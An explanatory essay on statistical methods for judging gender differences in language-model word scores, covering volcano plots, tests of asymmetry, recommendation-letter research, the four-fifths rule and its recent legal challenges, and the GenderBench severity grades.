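Geneticists often use a *volcano plot* to show thousands of comparisons at once, and it would suit word scores well. Each dimension is a dot whose horizontal position is its log ratio, so male-favouring dimensions are on the right and female-favouring ones on the left. The dot's height is −log₁₀ of the p-value, which is 1.3 for a p-value of .05 and 3 for .001. Vertical lines at −0.095 and 0.095 and a horizontal line at the significance threshold divide the plot into the four cases.

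Dot size can show the base rate, which matters because rare and common words end up in different places. With 4,200 answers for each gender, a log ratio of 0.05 has a height of about 14 for a common dimension with a coefficient of variation of 0.3. For a rare dimension with a coefficient of 2, the same log ratio has a height of only 0.6. Common words therefore tend to form a tall, narrow column near the centre, while rare words spread out near the bottom.

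If the dots far to the right are all small and those on the left are mostly large, base rates could explain why the male-favouring differences look larger. If dots of the same size reach further on the right than on the left, base rates can't be the whole explanation. The plot should include the dimensions that aren't significant, since leaving them out would hide the effect of selection. The heights of dots can't be compared between studies with different numbers of answers.

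### Testing the asymmetry itself

A plot can suggest an intensity asymmetry, but a claim about one needs its own test. This procedure would work for either interview study:

1. Choose the dimensions before generating any answers. Combine those that overlap, and drop any score for which a ratio has no meaning. This rules out picking dimensions because they give a particular result.
2. Split the names at random into two halves, and use one half to decide which gender each dimension favours. In the other half, a dimension that goes the opposite way counts as negative. This stops noise from adding to the intensity.
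3. In the second half, average the log ratios on each side and subtract the female-favouring average from the male-favouring one. Do the same with d. If the two scales agree, the asymmetry is not just a product of measuring differences as ratios. Then swap the halves, repeat, and average the results, so that no data go to waste.
4. Bootstrap the names (not the individual answers) within each half to get a 95% interval for the asymmetry. If it excludes zero, the result probably doesn't depend on a few unusual names. Because each name brings its scores on every dimension, the interval also allows for dimensions that rise and fall together.
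5. Shuffle the labels "man" and "woman" across the names and repeat the analysis many times. This shows what asymmetries the method produces when gender has no effect, and so rules out a result that chance or the scoring could have created.
6. Repeat the comparison using male-favouring and female-favouring dimensions with similar base rates. If the asymmetry remains, rare words are not the explanation.

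The last step can make a real difference. Four pairs of Memon's significant Italian dimensions have base rates within about 30% of each other:

| Male-favouring | Log ratio | Female-favouring | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pride | 0.203 | Sympathy | 0.195 |
| Money | 0.040 | Politeness | 0.098 |
| Achievement | 0.110 | Affection | 0.371 |
| Power | 0.065 | Party | 0.105 |

Across the four matched pairs, the average intensity is 0.10 on the male-favouring side and 0.19 on the female-favouring side. The gap is smaller across all 13 significant dimensions, where the averages are 0.13 and 0.17. Matching removes aggression and confusion, the two rarest dimensions, which had raised the male-favouring average. Leaving out the pair that includes affection narrows the gap, with averages of 0.10 and 0.13. Four pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, and they were drawn from dimensions that had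 already passed a significance test.

Shuffling the labels removes every gender difference, so the shuffled range shows what to expect from a model that ignores gender. A result outside that range rules out such a model, but the male-favouring and female-favouring differences could still be equally large. The interval from step 4 is better evidence about whether they are equal.

The other problem is that dimensions on which gender has no effect fall on either side at random and pull down the averages, especially on the side with fewer real differences. Suppose a model has three real male-favouring differences and nine real female-favouring ones, each with an absolute log ratio of 0.10. If eight other dimensions have no real difference and four land on each side, the average will be about 0.043 on the male-favouring side and 0.069 on the female-favouring side. The female-favouring side looks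 1.6 times as intense, although the real differences are all the same size. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis using only dimensions that were significant in the first half of the data.

### Does the wording affect decisions?

Even a well-established asymmetry may have no consequences. The most relevant evidence comes from letters of recommendation, because several studies have looked at both their wording and how people react to them.

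Madera, Hebl and Martin, in *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (2009), found that letters described women as more communal and less agentic than men. According to *Recommendation letters could cost women jobs, promotions* (2010), a news report on the research, the study covered 624 letters for 194 applicants to eight junior academic posts. The Monkey Cage (2010), a political science blog, describes a second study in which professors read letters with the signs of gender removed and rated how hireable the applicants were. Applicants whose letters used more communal language got lower ratings.

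The professors didn't know which applicants were women, so their reaction to an applicant's gender can't easily explain the result. But these were real letters, so the communal language wasn't assigned at random. A referee with little to say about someone's research might write about their kindness instead, and the limited praise for the research could have lowered the rating.

*Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, a later study by the same group, looked at phrases that cast doubt on an applicant, such as faint praise or hedging. It also used 624 letters, apparently the same collection, so its findings about how referees write are not independent of the earlier ones. Referees used more of these phrases for women. The researchers then asked 305 professors to evaluate letters and found that some types of phrase hurt men and women alike, so the disadvantage for women came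 from how often the phrases appeared in their letters.

Differences in wording appear in more than one collection of letters. Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda (2023), in *Gender Differences in Reference Letters*, analysed 12,000 letters for more than 3,700 economists seeking their first academic job. Women were more likely to receive "grindstone" descriptions, which emphasise hard work. Whether that harms them depends on whether employers take "hard-working" as praise or as a hint that they lack talent.

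The reader may also be a language model. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, researchers added different descriptions to otherwise identical résumés and asked models to estimate a salary. One version might describe a "decisive" applicant and a "technical lead", and another an "empathetic" applicant and a "people manager". An experiment with 300 résumés varied these descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The stereotypically male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role.

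This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the 2009 study, because the researchers controlled the wording. The effect is modest. Estimates for men were 0.98% to 2.82% higher when the descriptions and the other signs of gender changed together. Some of the descriptions also differ in more than tone, since a technical lead and a people manager do different jobs.

The differences in language in all these studies are more noticeable than the typical difference in generated answers. In Memon's Italian data, even the gap in affection is about one word in every 11 answers. If changing three descriptions in a résumé alters the estimated salary by 1%, and each contributes equally, a difference of one such description in every 11 résumés would change the average estimate by 0.03%. This calculation is rough because nobody has measured whether the effect of wording grows in proportion to the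 number of words.

### The four-fifths rule

US employment regulators have used a ratio as a threshold since 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other agencies issued guidelines that included the *four-fifths rule* (EEOC, 1978). If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of *adverse impact*, meaning that the hiring process disadvantages that group. An employer that hires 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.67, which is below the threshold.

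The guidelines also take significance into account. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small and the gap is not significant. In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim show why this is necessary by comparing two firms with the hiring rates above, one with 100 applicants of each gender and the other with ten of each. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated adverse impact against men.

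Raghavan and Kim rightly consider the larger firm's gap clearly more meaningful, but even that gap has a p-value of about .10 on a standard test, compared with .61 for the smaller firm. Courts often look at both the size of a gap and its significance. They have generally refused to treat the four-fifths ratio as decisive, although a ratio below the threshold can be enough to make an employer justify its hiring process. The EEOC's own guidance on hiring software, *Title VII and AI* (2023), repeats that the rule is no substitute for a significance test.

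The rule works badly when employers select very few people. Raghavan and Kim give these examples:

| | White applicants hired | Black applicants hired | Ratio | Difference per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very selective employer | 2% | 1.5% | 0.75 | 5 |
| Less selective employer | 90% | 73% | 0.81 | 170 |

Only the very selective employer falls below the threshold, although its process affects far fewer people. As with rare words, a tiny difference can produce a large ratio. Using rejection rates would reverse the result, because the very selective employer rejects almost equal shares of the two groups, while the less selective one rejects 10% of white applicants and 27% of Black applicants.

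Low selection rates also make the ratio unstable. An early study, *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, found that the rule can often miss real differences and often indicate ones that don't exist. If an employer has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and gives everyone the same 2% chance of a job, one group's rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's about 47% of the time by luck alone. If everyone has a 50% chance, this will almost never happen.

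The rule's legal future is doubtful. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines, then still in effect, were unlawful and unconstitutional. It objected that they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, and so pressure employers to consider race when hiring. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed the guidelines from its own regulations.

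The EEOC planned to rescind its version in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). By October it had sent the plan to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescission would not change the underlying statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which still allows claims based on unequal results. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't have the force of law either, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

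### Why four-fifths is the wrong threshold for word scores

Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of ratio to language in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages*. They asked older GPT models to choose ten words from a list to describe a man or a woman in a particular job, then divided how often each word appeared for women by how often it appeared for men to get a "disparity impact" score. Across six languages, communal words mostly scored above 1, and words for outstanding ability mostly scored below it.

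This is the inverse of the score ratio and a reasonable way to describe the differences. But 0.8 does not mark the point where they become unacceptable, because getting a job is a benefit, while a higher score for affection or aggression may help an applicant, hurt them or have no effect.

The threshold would also correspond to very different word counts for different dimensions. If pronouns make up 15% of the words in one gender's answers, the other gender's share would have to fall below 12%, a drop of more than six words in a 200-word answer. For a category that makes up 0.05% of words, the threshold would be a difference of one word in every 50 answers of that length.

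A researcher could make word scores more like hiring decisions by setting a cutoff and counting the answers above it, but the result would depend on the cutoff. Raghavan and Kim describe this problem for software that scores job candidates. If the scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.2, a cutoff that about half of all answers pass gives a ratio of 0.85, while one that only about 2% pass gives a ratio of 0.62. The same scores therefore meet the four-fifths rule at the first cutoff but not at the second. Raghavan and Kim conclude that such tests are poorly suited to finding discrimination in generated text.

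### Severity grades

GenderBench (2025), an open-source set of tests for gender bias in language models, has thresholds designed for the purpose. Each model gets a grade from A to D on each test:

- A means no detectable harmful behaviour.
- B means low-intensity harm, often too subtle to notice.
- C means noticeable harm that may affect users.
- D means harm in most of the interactions tested.

The grades start with what a test can detect, move to what a user would notice, and end with how common the harm is. These boundaries are more meaningful than a p-value of .05, though they mix three different ideas.

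GenderBench calculates a confidence interval for each result and gives the model the best grade that the interval touches. If the boundary between A and B were 0.05, a model with an interval from 0.06 to 0.08 would get a B, while one with an interval from 0.02 to 0.12 would get an A, although both intervals are centred on 0.07. A model gets a B or worse only if its entire interval is beyond the boundary, so the grading works like a minimum-effect test. This avoids giving a model a bad grade on weak evidence, but it also means that a model can get an A because there is too little data. Showing that a model's bias is small would require an equivalence test.

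One of the tests measures stereotypical vocabulary in business messages written for men and women, which is close to what the interview studies measured. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the theoretical maximum), seven of the 12 models scored 0.000 and the highest score was 0.022. Scores ranged from 0.571 to 0.842 on a test of how closely the gender of invented characters followed job stereotypes. The tests measure different things, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but the models seem to have stereotyped much more when choosing a character's gender than when choosing words for business messages. All 12 models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

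### Do tiny differences matter at scale?

Simple arithmetic supports the argument that small differences matter. Suppose employers select about 2% of applicants using a score that favours men by d = 0.05. They would select about 2.12% of men and 1.88% of women. The ratio of 0.89 satisfies the four-fifths rule, but with a million applicants of each gender, about 2,400 fewer women than men would be selected.

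Small disadvantages can also accumulate. If a woman is 1% less likely than a man to pass each of ten stages in a career, and the effects are independent, she is almost 10% less likely to pass them all. Human referees have different habits, so one person's bias may partly offset another's. Language models may vary less. GenderBench found that the models it tested behaved very similarly and usually favoured the same gender on a given test. If so, an applicant could not avoid the bias by switching to another model.

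One argument against giving small differences much weight is that employers consider qualifications, experience and much else besides wording, and applicants often edit what a model writes. If one extra communal word has no effect on a reader, repeating it across a million texts has no effect either. Raghavan and Kim also warn that a test with enough data will detect small, idiosyncratic biases that may not justify legal action.

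The bias in the human writing that a model replaces also matters. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, students working without AI wrote plans with a gender gap in agency of 0.118, compared with 0.032 for students whose assistant was instructed to avoid stereotypes. The groups were small, but a slightly biased model could still be an improvement on people with a larger bias.

The argument from scale is strongest when a model makes or directly influences decisions, because even a rare change in outcome is a loss for someone. It is much weaker for word counts, since nobody has shown that differences as small as most of those Memon reports change any outcomes. An experiment could test this by giving employers the same letter with zero, one, two or four communal words added. If their ratings fell steadily with each word, small differences would add up across many applicants. If the ratings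 changed only at four words, most of the differences found in generated interview answers would probably be harmless on their own.
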